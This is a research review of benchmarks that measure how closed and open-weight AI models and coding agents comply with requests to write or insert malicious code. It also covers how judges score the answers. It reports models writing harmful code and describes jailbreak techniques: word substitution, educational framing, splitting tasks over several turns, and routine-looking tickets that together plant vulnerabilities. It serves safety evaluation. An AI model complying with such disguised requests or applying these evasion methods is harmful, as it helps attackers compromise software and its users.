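# How far closed and open-weight AI models help insert malicious code into software

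## What counts as helping to insert malicious code, and how it is measured

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write and edit software. Programmers give them whole tasks, and people with bad intentions can do the same. Malicious insertion means adding code to existing software to harm its users or owner, such as a routine in a payroll program that copies bank details to an outsider, or a hidden login on a company's website. Since 2023, researchers have built tests of whether AI models help with requests for malicious code, and some also check whether the code works. The results depend on the model, on whether its developer lets people download it, and to a surprising degree on how researchers measure help.

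### Malicious insertion and its neighbours

MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the result of such an insertion as "embedded malicious code", number 506 in its standard catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE D3FEND's *Embedded Malicious Code* defines this as a product containing code that "appears to be malicious in nature". CVE Find's *CWE-506 Detail* (2006) has a fuller and more useful description, in which the term generally means a program that performs a useful service but exploits its user's rights in a way the user does not intend. According to GCVE's *CWE-506*, one or two lines almost anywhere in an application can hide a serious attack.

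CVELogic's *CWE-506* lists a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a package for building AI applications, on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install components.

Writing standalone malware is different from inserting malicious code into existing software. Someone who asks a model for a standalone keylogger (a program that records what a person types) doesn't need to know anyone else's code, but still has to get the program onto a victim's machine. With an insertion, the host software already has users and permissions, and the difficulty is making the new code fit without breaking anything. Most published tests cover standalone malware. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code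 requests and found supply-chain attacks in only two of them. Much of what people believe about insertion is therefore extrapolated from standalone malware.

An attacker can also plant a vulnerability, for example by leaving out a length check, and exploit it later. The code then contains no harmful function, and if a reviewer finds the flaw, the attacker can call it a mistake. *Backdoors*, a paper that offers a formal definition of "backdoor" because the term had none, includes this deniability in its analysis. The line between planting a vulnerability and inserting malicious code is blurred. MITRE notes a suspicion that descriptions of ordinary weaknesses can often fit malicious code too, but adds that nobody has studied this closely.

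Finally, models write insecure code by accident. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five current models 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. None of the requests were harmful, so training a model to refuse harmful requests would not have helped.

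Two kinds of test follow from this, and Young and Moody complain that researchers keep confusing them. In a refusal test, researchers make a plainly malicious request and record whether the model declines. In a vulnerability test, they make an ordinary request and check the resulting code for exploitable flaws. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Refusal tests also mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations of how an attack works. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, sorted 6,675 prompts from eight collections and found 4,748 requests for executable malicious code and 1,923 for harmful knowledge. In unpublished work that Young and Moody describe in their review, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but complied far more often with matching requests for code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on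 the model. A single refusal rate over a mixed set therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each kind it contains.

### Closed models, open-weight models and coding agents

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a host, and they never see the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and change it. Some companies, though, let customers train a closed model further through the service. Most developers who release weights keep the training code and data to themselves, so "open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.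 It also stresses that a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

Closed and open-weight models can both be used in a coding agent, which connects a model to tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent can make a change, run the program, read any error message and try again. It can also study the host software before inserting malicious code, which a chatbot answering a single message cannot do. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used a coding agent daily at work.

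A safeguard against misuse can sit in three places.

- **In the weights.** The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, or removes dangerous material from the training data. This protection travels with a download, but so does the ability to train it away again (safeguard removal).
- **In filters around the model.** A misuse classifier, a separate program, reads what goes in or comes out and blocks what looks harmful.
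- **In control over access.** The provider decides who gets an account, watches for signs of misuse and cuts off offenders.

A closed model can have all of these. A host that serves an open-weight model can add filters and account checks too, but an attacker can avoid them by downloading the weights and running the model directly. When researchers test a closed model through its service, the refusals they count may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, whereas tests of an open-weight model they run themselves usually measure only the model's own refusals.

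### The chance of a harmful result

A request for malicious code leads to harm only if the model goes along with it, the code does its job, and nobody catches it in time. The chance of all this happening is a product:

P(harmful result) = P(complies) × P(code works, given compliance) × P(goes unnoticed, given that it works)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | Complies | Code works | Goes unnoticed | Harmful result |
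|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| Open-weight model | 70% | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| Same open-weight model, more skilled | 70% | 80% | 50% | 28% |

The open-weight model complies fourteen times as often as the closed one, but it is only seven times as likely to produce a harmful result, because its code works half as often. Once its coding skill matches the closed model's, the risk doubles even if it complies no more often. Measuring only refusals would overstate the initial gap between the models and miss the later increase in risk.

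These are chances per request, and attackers can ask again. If every attempt were independent, someone using the invented closed model would need about 35 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with five for the less skilled open-weight model. Repeated requests to a closed service also leave a record that its provider can act on, whereas no provider monitors a private copy. With either model, a failed insertion may put the victim on guard if a reviewer discovers it.

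The formula's success rate, the chance that code works given compliance, covers only the requests a model accepted, and those may be easier or milder than the ones it refused. Multiplying a compliance rate from one benchmark by a success rate from another can therefore give a badly wrong answer.

Most tests measure only part of whether a model complies, writes malicious code that works, and gets it past review. Benchmarks that consist of prompts usually measure only compliance. Tests of coding agents in existing codebases measure compliance and, if the researchers run the code, whether it works. Tests of skill assume the model is willing and measure whether it can produce working attack code, or whether its insertions get past a reviewer or an automated monitor.

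Other tests define compliance differently. In attacks on a developer's tools, such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), the developer requests something harmless, and the test measures whether the agent follows the planted instruction. If nobody requests malicious code, the relevant measure is how likely the agent is to insert it on its own. Researchers who test safeguards typically compare compliance with and without the safeguard.

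*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published match to the formula. It reports the share of all requests that an agent complied with, the share that also yielded harmful code, the share where that code also had valid syntax, and the share where it also ran to the end without an error. Each group is a subset of the one before, so dividing a later rate by an earlier one gives the chance that a request at the earlier stage reached the later one. When agents started from an empty folder, they complied with 61% of requests on average and produced harmful code that ran in 27%, so about 45% of compliant attempts ended in running code. Code that runs without an error may still fail to do the intended harm, since a program can exit cleanly without having stolen anything. The study did not measure whether anyone would have noticed the malicious code.

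### How researchers score an answer

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The compliance rate is the share that it tries to fulfil, whether or not the result works. The two add up to 100% only if the scorer must label every answer as either a refusal or compliance. Saha and colleagues, for example, also allow the verdict "unclear".

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the harmful result a study defines, and the definitions vary widely. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that studies often count goals instead of single attempts, so a request counts as a success if any one of many tries gets through. They examined a comparison of two jailbreaks (ways of wording or staging a request so that a model trained to refuse it complies) in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The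 first had 392 tries at each request and the second had only one, so the comparison could not show which method was better. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Researchers must then decide whether each answer counts as a success. The crudest method is to search it for stock refusal phrases and count everything else as compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how inaccurate this can be. They translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. Keyword matching put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, while an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's answers, put it at 2.7%. For one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

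Human labels are the usual standard for checking other methods, but experts who can read malicious code are expensive, so most studies use people only to check a sample. How well LLM judges agree with human labels depends on the judge and the question. Saha and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 outputs and found three disagreements, all involving the verdict "unclear". In a harder case described in the Young and Moody review, three experts labelled 300 responses to malware requests, and the researchers graded quality on four levels. GPT-4o matched about 80% of the human labels, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini matched about 67%. When the researchers merged the four levels into two, GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 90%.

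Some researchers use a panel of judges and report how often its members agree. Young and Moody used five models to sort their prompts, and all five agreed on 76.9% of them. This suggests the sorting was fairly consistent, but the models could all make the same mistake. Sorting requests is also easier than judging whether code would do harm.

Using a malware scanner to score code avoids relying on a language model's opinion. RedCode, one of the collections in the review, scored generated programs with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Scanners are best at recognising code that resembles known malware, so they suit tests in which models write standalone malicious programs. They probably suit insertions less well, because two added lines that use the host program's own functions may not resemble any known malware.

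Running the code gives the most direct evidence. Researchers do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no damage. In vulnerability tests, they also attack the finished program with prepared exploits. Sun and colleagues explain that a successful exploit proves the flaw is there, but the program may still have other flaws if the exploit fails.

All this makes figures from different studies hard to compare. The thirteen collections in the Young and Moody review range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and mix direct requests with jailbreaks in different proportions. None included a standard measure of how much independent raters agreed on the refusal labels. The reviewers chose not to pool the refusal rates because they judged that the average would be impossible to interpret.

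A judge can make different errors on different models, so using the same judge for every model does not remove the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge correctly flags 90% of the successful attacks on one model and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%. If it correctly flags 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other model, the measured rate is 46%. A 14-point gap between a closed and an open-weight model could therefore come entirely from the judge's errors.

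## Tests that ask models for malicious code in a prompt

The simplest way to test whether a model will help with malicious code is to send it a request and label the answer. Researchers call a fixed set of such requests a prompt benchmark, and four of these cover the main designs. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) asked 11 models to write malicious code from a description, or to complete or translate malicious code supplied in the prompt. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied 11 jailbreaks to each of 320 malware requests and tested 29 models on the resulting benchmark, MalwareBench. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) split requests over several turns of a conversation and tested 20 models. *CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) used its own jailbreak against ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

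In all four studies, a language model graded the answers and nobody ran the code, so the results measure compliance and are weak evidence of whether the code works. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced most of that generation, so the refusal rates are out of date. The patterns may last longer, especially which kinds of request models comply with and how much the measured gap between closed and open-weight models depends on the researchers' choices.

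### Plain requests

Chen and colleagues based their requests on 392 malware-related repositories from GitHub. They had GPT-3.5 summarise what the programs did and corrected the summaries by hand, which gave them 182 requests. Eighty contained a giveaway word such as "virus" or "attack", and 102 described a harmful function without one. On average, the models refused 60.8% of the requests with a giveaway word and 28.4% of those without.

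The two groups describe different programs, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but the drop is large for most of the models. GPT-4 went from 75.0% to 35.3%, and CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight coding model from Meta, went from 78.8% to 18.6%. The drop is concerning because an attacker can describe most malicious insertions in neutral terms. Code that copies records to another server is normal in a backup tool but malicious in a payroll program whose owner never agreed to it, and the prompt need not mention the owner.

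Detail had the opposite effect in MalwareBench. Twelve of the models received the 320 requests without any jailbreak, and they refused 66.7% of the detailed ones and 47.5% of the vague ones. Perhaps a precise specification makes the malicious purpose easier to recognize. Refusal also varied with the type of attack. Across all 29 models, with jailbreaks applied, it averaged 71.4% for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working, but 37.8% for information theft. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be uneven training data or uneven strictness in the filters of closed models. Another possible reason is that lawful software also records screens and tracks locations. Stealing information is an obvious reason to insert malicious code, so a benchmark's overall refusal rate may overstate how often models refuse the requests most relevant to this report.

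### Code to complete or translate

Models refused much less often when the prompt contained code. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 completion prompts, most of which contained a malicious program with a gap and a comment describing what the missing code had done. The gaps averaged 3.8 lines, and the longest was 17. Another 91 prompts asked the model to translate a whole malicious program into a different programming language.

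| Task | Average refusal rate, 11 models |
|---|---|
| Write code from a description, all versions | 40.4% |
| – with a giveaway word | 60.8% |
| – without a giveaway word | 28.4% |
| – without a giveaway word, plus a jailbreak | 36.2% |
| Complete or translate supplied code, both tasks | 11.5% |
| – complete | 15.4% |
| – translate | 7.3% |

All eleven models refused less often when working on supplied code. GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 53.9% to 8.9%, and GPT-3.5 refused no translation requests.

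Code completion is the task in these benchmarks closest to malicious insertion. The model has to read someone else's program, work out its structure and write a few lines that fit, none of which is needed to write a standalone keylogger. Chen and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to detect harmful requests when working with existing code. If they are right, the same weakness could appear when that code is a company's website.

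The completion task in RMCBench only partly resembles inserting malicious code into software, though. The surrounding program was already malicious, and the missing lines could be harmless in themselves. The judge was still instructed to count any completion as compliance, because it finished a malicious program. In an insertion, the surrounding program is harmless and the new lines do the harm. A model might find that easier to spot, because the harmful function has to appear somewhere in the request, or harder, because the code around it looks legitimate. RMCBench's results can't show which is true. The translation task resembles insertion even less, since anyone who asks for a translation already has the malware.

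Chen and colleagues also conclude that models refuse less as the input gets longer. This would matter a great deal for large codebases, but their figures don't support it. For completion, they give 65.7% for the shortest prompts, 24.3% for the next band and so on down to zero. These percentages add up to 100, so they show how the refusals were spread across prompt lengths. To tell whether models refused long prompts less often, we would also need to know how many prompts fell into each band.

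GPT-4's labels are reasonably accurate. The researchers checked 269 of them by hand and, by their published counts, agreed with 237, or 88%, though they report a weighted accuracy of 96.2%. In 27 of the 32 mismatches, GPT-4 counted a muddled or irrelevant answer as compliance. It identified all 60 genuine refusals and wrongly labelled five other answers as refusals, so the refusal rates should be about right.

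### Disguised requests

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that jailbreaks cut the average refusal rate in MalwareBench from 60.93% to 39.92%. The paper's tables give a smaller drop, from 61.12% to 49.65%, but the first average covers twelve models given plain requests and the second covers 29 given jailbroken ones. Among the twelve models that took both tests, refusal averaged 61.1% without jailbreaks and 53.5% with them. This comparison is also rough, because the plain figures seem to come from one judge and the jailbroken figures from an average of three. Two of the twelve, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, refused more often with jailbreaks than without.

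Jailbreaks can still matter, because the average covers eleven methods and some of them increased refusals. Models refused 31.9% of requests under the most effective method, which replaces malicious words with harmless ones, and 73.0% under the least effective, which puts the request in code. The most effective method also differed from model to model. Under a jailbreak that conceals the letters of the request in other text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 18.0% of requests, while GPT-4o refused 99.4%.

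With all eleven jailbreak methods weighted equally, the average refusal rate is 56.7% for the ten closed models and 45.9% for the 19 open-weight ones. If an attacker knows which method works best on each model and uses it, the averages fall to 25.4% and 20.9%, and the gap between the two groups narrows from 10.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

In RMCBench, jailbreaks similarly made some models refuse more often. Its 100 jailbreak prompts combined the neutrally worded requests with templates from a public website, most of them written for ChatGPT. These prompts lowered GPT-3.5's refusal rate to 4.0%. But GPT-4 refused more often with a jailbreak than without one (56.0% against 35.3%), as did DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open-weight model (76.0% against 44.1%). Well-known templates may themselves trigger refusals.

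CySecBench shows most clearly how much closed models can differ under the same attack. Wahréus and colleagues used OpenAI's models to generate 12,662 prompts covering ten kinds of cyberattack, and ran a subset through a jailbreak that presents the request as teaching material. Their success rate is the share of attempts that GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave the top score of five. That score required a comprehensive answer that included executable code.

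| Closed model | Success, CySecBench prompts | Success, general harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 88.4% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude | 17.4% | 1.0% |

Gemini and Claude differ by 71 percentage points, so closed models have no typical success rate. Gemini and ChatGPT were nearly level on AdvBench, the older collection of general harmful requests in the last column, so we can't infer how a model handles cybersecurity requests from its general record. The study has two problems, both too small to explain the 71-point gap. The text describes 1,000 test prompts but the caption of the results implies 500, and when the researchers read through 500 prompts from the whole collection, 29 were harmless or made no sense.

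### Requests split over several turns

In the benchmarks so far, the whole request arrives in one message. Zhou and colleagues split malicious tasks into up to five smaller ones, which an attacker would send one after another in the same conversation. The early steps look like ordinary programming, such as listing files in a folder, and the purpose becomes clear later, if at all. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, wrote all the prompts, including single-message jailbreaks and 3,601 split conversations.

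Several models that resisted jailbreaks in a single message fairly well refused much less often when the task was split across several messages. The refusal rate fell by 54.1 percentage points for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 37.5 for Claude Haiku. These drops may understate the problem, because the researchers wrote the conversations in advance, while a real attacker could react to each answer and rephrase a step that failed.

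A low refusal rate is harder to interpret here than with a blunt request for ransomware. A model that refused every request to list files would be useless to programmers, so a model should help until the purpose is evident and then stop. The judge in this study counted even partial or indirect help as a failure, so some of the recorded failures may be models that helped reasonably at first but stopped too late.

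Splitting a task suits malicious insertion particularly well because programmers normally build software in small changes. MoCHA also includes a category close to insertion, the logic bomb, which is code that lies dormant until a date or event triggers it, often inside a program that otherwise works normally. Zhou and colleagues tested logic bombs in a separate set of 200 prompts. All 20 models refused fewer of these than of the 200 prompts drawn from the other categories. Amazon's Nova Pro, the most resistant model overall, refused 43.0% of the logic bomb prompts and 66.0% of the others, while GPT-4o refused 27.5% and 39.0%.

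The same study shows that low refusal rates were partly due to how the models were trained. The researchers further trained nine open-weight models on about 10,000 of their prompts, mixed with ordinary programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B then refused 79.8% of the test prompts, up from 49.0%, while its score on standard programming tests fell only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.3%. The training also increased refusals of requests for logic bombs, although it had included no such requests. Simply instructing the models to reject malicious requests was less effective. It raised one small Qwen model's refusal rate from 14.3% to 28.5% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 22.8% to 18.3%.

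### Closed against open-weight models

Three of the four benchmarks tested both closed and open-weight models. The averages below come from the refusal rates the researchers published for each model, with every model weighted equally.

| Study | Requests | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Code from a description | 41.7% (2 models) | 40.1% (9) |
| Chen and colleagues | Supplied code to complete or translate | 5.5% (2) | 12.9% (9) |
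| Li and colleagues | Plain requests | 72.1% (4) | 55.6% (8) |
| Li and colleagues | Eleven jailbreaks | 56.7% (10) | 45.9% (19) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Jailbreaks, split requests and others | 33.8% (7) | 18.2% (13) |

Closed models refused more often than open-weight models in the two benchmarks from 2025, by 11 to 16 percentage points. In RMCBench, the two groups refused about equally often when asked to write code from a description, and the open-weight models refused more often when given existing code. But RMCBench tested only two closed models, both from OpenAI, which is too few to represent closed models in general.

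The refusal rates of closed and open-weight models overlap heavily in every study. In MoCHA, the closed models' rates ranged from 13.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 54.5% (Nova Pro), and those of the models that the researchers class as open ranged from 2.5% (StableCode-3B) to 49.0% (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B). Qwen2.5-Coder-14B therefore had a higher rate than six of the seven closed models. In MalwareBench, the open-weight CodeLlama-70B refused 76.9% of jailbroken requests, almost as many as o1-preview (77.3%), the best closed model. The open-weight groups also include many more small models, which could account for part of the difference in averages.

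MalwareBench also offers a rare chance to see how much the judge matters, since three different models labelled the same answers.

| Judge | Closed | Open-weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 40.5% | 13.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 62.3% | 2.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.5% | 35.0% | 16.5 points |

Li and colleagues would have found practically no difference between closed and open-weight models if they had used only GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a clear difference if they had used only Llama 3.3. Their results are a real example of the distortion that the previous section illustrated with invented error rates.

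GPT-4o-mini's verdicts seem the least reliable. On 300 answers that experts had labelled, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on whether an answer was a refusal 89.7% of the time, Llama 3.3 87.0% and GPT-4o-mini 74.0%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were answers that it wrongly counted as refusals. Small and old open-weight models often produced irrelevant text, and GPT-4o-mini probably counted much of this as refusal. It put StarCoder2-15B's refusal rate at 73.8%, compared with 40.6% from GPT-4o and 27.4% from Llama 3.3. The previous section repeated a figure of 80% for GPT-4o's agreement from the review by Young and Moody, but GPT-4o matched the experts' labels exactly, on both refusal and quality, for 67.7% of answers. The 80% is its agreement after the researchers merged the four quality levels into two.

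CySecBench relied on GPT-4o-mini alone. It used a different scale and different instructions, so it may not have the same bias, but its success rates are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

MalwareBench grades the quality of each response, which helps separate a model's willingness to write malicious code from its skill at doing so. A refusal scored 0, an irrelevant answer 1, and a full answer with well-developed code 4. CodeGen-350M, a very small open-weight model, refused 54.6% of jailbroken requests and averaged 0.57 points. Dividing that average by the 45.4% of requests it did not refuse gives about 1.3 points per answer, so most of its answers were worthless to an attacker. The same calculation gives about 3.6 for o1-preview, a closed reasoning model, and 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight one. The judges therefore rated the two models' answers about equally useful, but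 o1-preview refused 77.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-R1 refused 33.5%.

Some of those refusals may come from a filter outside the closed model. Li and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, the ordinary one and one they label "nosafe". The ordinary version refused 65.5% of jailbroken requests, and the "nosafe" version refused 54.2%. If the label means that a filter was off, turning it off removed about a sixth of GPT-4o's refusals in this test.

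### Why the refusal rates cannot be combined

It's tempting to line these benchmarks up and read off a trend, say from 28.7% average refusal in RMCBench to 49.7% in MalwareBench. But the requests differ so much that the result would mean little. Zhou and colleagues ran nine small open-weight models on coding prompts from four older collections as well as their own, which shows what happens when the model stays the same and only the prompts change. These are the refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

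| Prompt collection | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| AdvBench (coding prompts) | 97.2% |
| HarmBench (coding prompts) | 77.3% |
| MaliciousGPT | 22.2% |
| MoCHA | 20.5% |
| RMCBench | 12.9% |

This model appears safe on AdvBench but almost defenceless on RMCBench. AdvBench supplied only 36 coding prompts, most of them blunt one-line requests, and six of the nine models refused all 36.

Young and Moody review thirteen collections and trace such differences to how researchers build the prompts. They count seven methods, including writing requests by hand, mining real malware repositories and having a language model generate thousands of variations. They also sort the collections by what the model receives (a description, existing code or an agent's task), by whether the request comes in one message or several, and by whether it is direct, disguised or apparently innocent. Most collections fall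 into a few of the possible combinations. Ten of the thirteen use only single messages, and MoCHA is the only one they found that splits a request over a conversation. An average over published benchmarks would therefore mostly reflect which kinds of prompt researchers happened to release.

The reviewers made at least one mistake in their map. Zhou and colleagues added jailbreak strategies to about half of their split conversations, but the reviewers say that no collection combines split requests with explicit jailbreaks.

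The benchmarks also differ in what counts as compliance. In RMCBench, an answer that explains how to write the malicious code counts. In MoCHA, so does suggesting a suitable tool. In CySecBench, an explanation without executable code cannot earn the top mark, so it doesn't count as a success. These choices matter because Young and Moody found in their unpublished tests that models complied less often with requests for code than with requests for explanations. The rate for code is the relevant one for malicious insertion. Other researchers cannot yet inspect the study, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

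Then there is the reliability of the labels. The usual statistic for agreement among several raters is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose raters label 90% of a model's answers as compliance and 10% as refusal, and any two of them agree on 90% of the answers. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The correction matters most when nearly all answers fall into one category, as with supplied code in RMCBench, where the judge labelled 85% of answers as compliance.

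None of the thirteen collections reports such a figure. Checks like those in RMCBench and MalwareBench are useful, but they measure how well a judge matches a human verdict, not how often independent humans would agree with each other. Young and Moody cite a study by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations correlated with human ratings at only 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Young and Moody recommend using panels of judges from different companies and reporting kappa alongside every refusal rate. A panel would help with the kind of disagreement seen in MalwareBench, but not with mistakes that all its members share.

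### The requests that are missing

The collections also cover some subjects much more than others. Young and Moody merged their categories into a common list of 22 and estimated how many prompts fall under each. Trojans, spyware, ransomware, phishing and a few other popular categories have several thousand prompts in total. Supply-chain attacks appear in RedCode, as part of its material on software dependencies, and in ASTRA, a 2025 collection where roughly 60 of the 1,995 prompts are on the subject. Young and Moody's estimates are rough because some collections don't publish a breakdown, so they had to assume an even spread across categories.

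Sixty prompts are too few to say much about how models differ, especially when divided by type of attack and wording. The format also limits these tests, because a single prompt can hold only a fragment of the kind of component that a supply-chain attack tampers with. The longest code prompt in RMCBench was about 3,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or a few hundred lines of code. Real projects are often hundreds of times larger, and a model that cannot open their files cannot find out where an insertion would fit.

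## Tests of coding agents working inside an existing codebase

Tests of coding agents are closer to real insertion than single prompts are, because an agent can open files that don't fit into a prompt. In one such benchmark, closed models lost their advantage over open-weight ones once the agent started from code that was already malicious. In clean software, the few closed models tested so far rarely make a harmful change when one request describes the whole change, but they often make it when someone splits it into ordinary-looking tasks.

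### Three workspaces and four checks

Saha and colleagues built JAWS-Bench to see how much the starting code matters. They used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that works with many models, and gave it three kinds of workspace:

- an empty folder, with one of the 182 requests from RMCBench that ask for malicious code from a description
- a single unfinished malicious file, also from RMCBench, with a gap for the agent to fill (100 tasks)
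- a malicious project of several files in which one function is missing its body (180 tasks)

No existing collection contained projects of the last kind, so the researchers had an uncensored open-weight model write them. They then checked by hand and with two scanning tools that each project worked as intended.

Each result gets up to four checks. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decides whether the agent complied and then whether the result is harmful. If it is harmful, software checks the syntax, and a separate agent runs the program in a sandbox to see whether it finishes without an error. The researchers checked by hand 50 of the verdicts on whether the code ran, and agreed with all of them.

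All the percentages below are shares of all requests, averaged over models.

| Workspace | Complied | Harmful result | Valid syntax | Ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, all 7 models | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| Empty, without Llama 3 8B | 56.2% | 54.3% | 49.6% | 28.1% |
| Single file, 6 models | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Multi-file project, 6 models | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

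The published average for the empty workspace includes Llama 3 8B, a small model missing from the other two averages. The second row excludes it to make the comparison fair, which makes the rise in compliance look slightly larger. For the multi-file projects, the paper's abstract gives 75% success and 32% "deployable" code, slightly above the 74.1% and 31.3% in its full results.

In the single-file and multi-file tests, the judge counts any completion of the malicious program as harmful, much as in RMCBench, so "success" is a weaker standard than in the empty workspace. The 71% and 74% are therefore close to the share of tasks in which the agent filled in the missing code.

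The judge also counts an unfilled gap as a refusal. In about half of the single-file runs, the agent tried at least one edit that failed, often because it couldn't find the text to replace. In about 11% it never recovered. Some apparent refusals are therefore failed edits. An agent that was equally willing to comply but better at editing would score as more dangerous.

Only 4.3% of the single-file attempts ran, which Saha and colleagues attribute partly to botched edits, missing components and programs with no proper starting point. They attribute the higher rate in multi-file projects, 31.3%, to the richer context, which shows the agent how the parts fit together. That is plausible, but the surrounding code may simply have been in better shape, because the model that wrote those projects had instructions to make them deployable and to include files for building and running them. Software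 that an attacker wants to corrupt usually works already, so the multi-file test is probably more realistic in this respect.

### Closed and open-weight models in JAWS-Bench

The next table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful result, with the share that also ran in brackets.

| Model | Empty | Single file | Multi-file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 32.0% (19.4%) | 88.0% (7.0%) | 90.6% (43.9%) |
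| o1 (closed) | 22.6% (10.3%) | 53.0% (4.0%) | 60.6% (16.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 78.0% (41.5%) | 84.0% (3.0%) | 88.3% (41.1%) |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 48.9% (33.7%) | 94.0% (8.0%) | 86.8% (42.9%) |
| Mistral Large (open-weight) | 74.3% (41.2%) | 55.0% (4.0%) | 73.1% (23.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open-weight) | 70.2% (22.7%) | 53.0% (0.0%) | 45.0% (20.0%) |
| **Closed average** | 27.3% (14.8%) | 70.5% (5.5%) | 75.6% (30.3%) |
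| **Open-weight average** | 67.8% (34.8%) | 71.5% (3.8%) | 73.3% (31.8%) |

In the empty workspace, the open-weight models produced harmful code about two and a half times as often as the closed ones. When the workspace already contained malicious code, the two groups' rates were nearly equal. Most of the change comes from GPT-4.1, whose rate rose from 32.0% with only a written request to 90.6% with a half-finished malicious program.

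This doesn't prove that closed and open-weight models are equally willing, though. Both closed models come from OpenAI, and their results differ by 30 points in the multi-file test. The scoring also makes models that comply but fail to produce a harmful result look less willing than they are. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 85.0% of the multi-file requests, but only 45.0% ended in a harmful result.

Wording affected the results in the empty workspace, as it had in RMCBench itself. Requests with a giveaway word such as "attack" led to harmful code 44.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.7% for neutrally worded requests. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 15.0% and 49.0%. The paper's main text reports a larger rise for o1, from 18.8% to 64.7%, but the 64.7% appears to be an error. The detailed results give 26.5% instead, and only that figure is consistent with o1's overall rate of 22.6%.

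### Harmful changes to clean software

The JAWS-Bench tasks with existing code, like the completion task in RMCBench, involve finishing a program that is already malicious, so they are a poor test of inserting malicious code into a clean one.

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) starts with clean web applications and 199 sets of three tickets, the short task descriptions that software teams use to assign work. Each ticket looks routine, but together the three changes create a vulnerability. In one set, the agent adds a free-form data field to user accounts, lets users edit it, and fixes a bug that stops the edits from being saved. Any logged-in user can then store attributes that other parts of the program might wrongly trust. After the last ticket, the researchers start the application and run a prepared exploit against it to test whether the flaw is real, rather than relying on a judge.

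Nine agents received the tickets one at a time, with no memory of earlier conversations. Four of them also got a single request describing the whole change. The attack success rate for the tickets is the share of working applications that the exploit broke.

| Model | Three tickets | One request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (closed) | 85.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 70.4% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 70.1% | – |
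| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 69.0% | – |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 65.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 65.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 61.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 53.3% | 1.9% |

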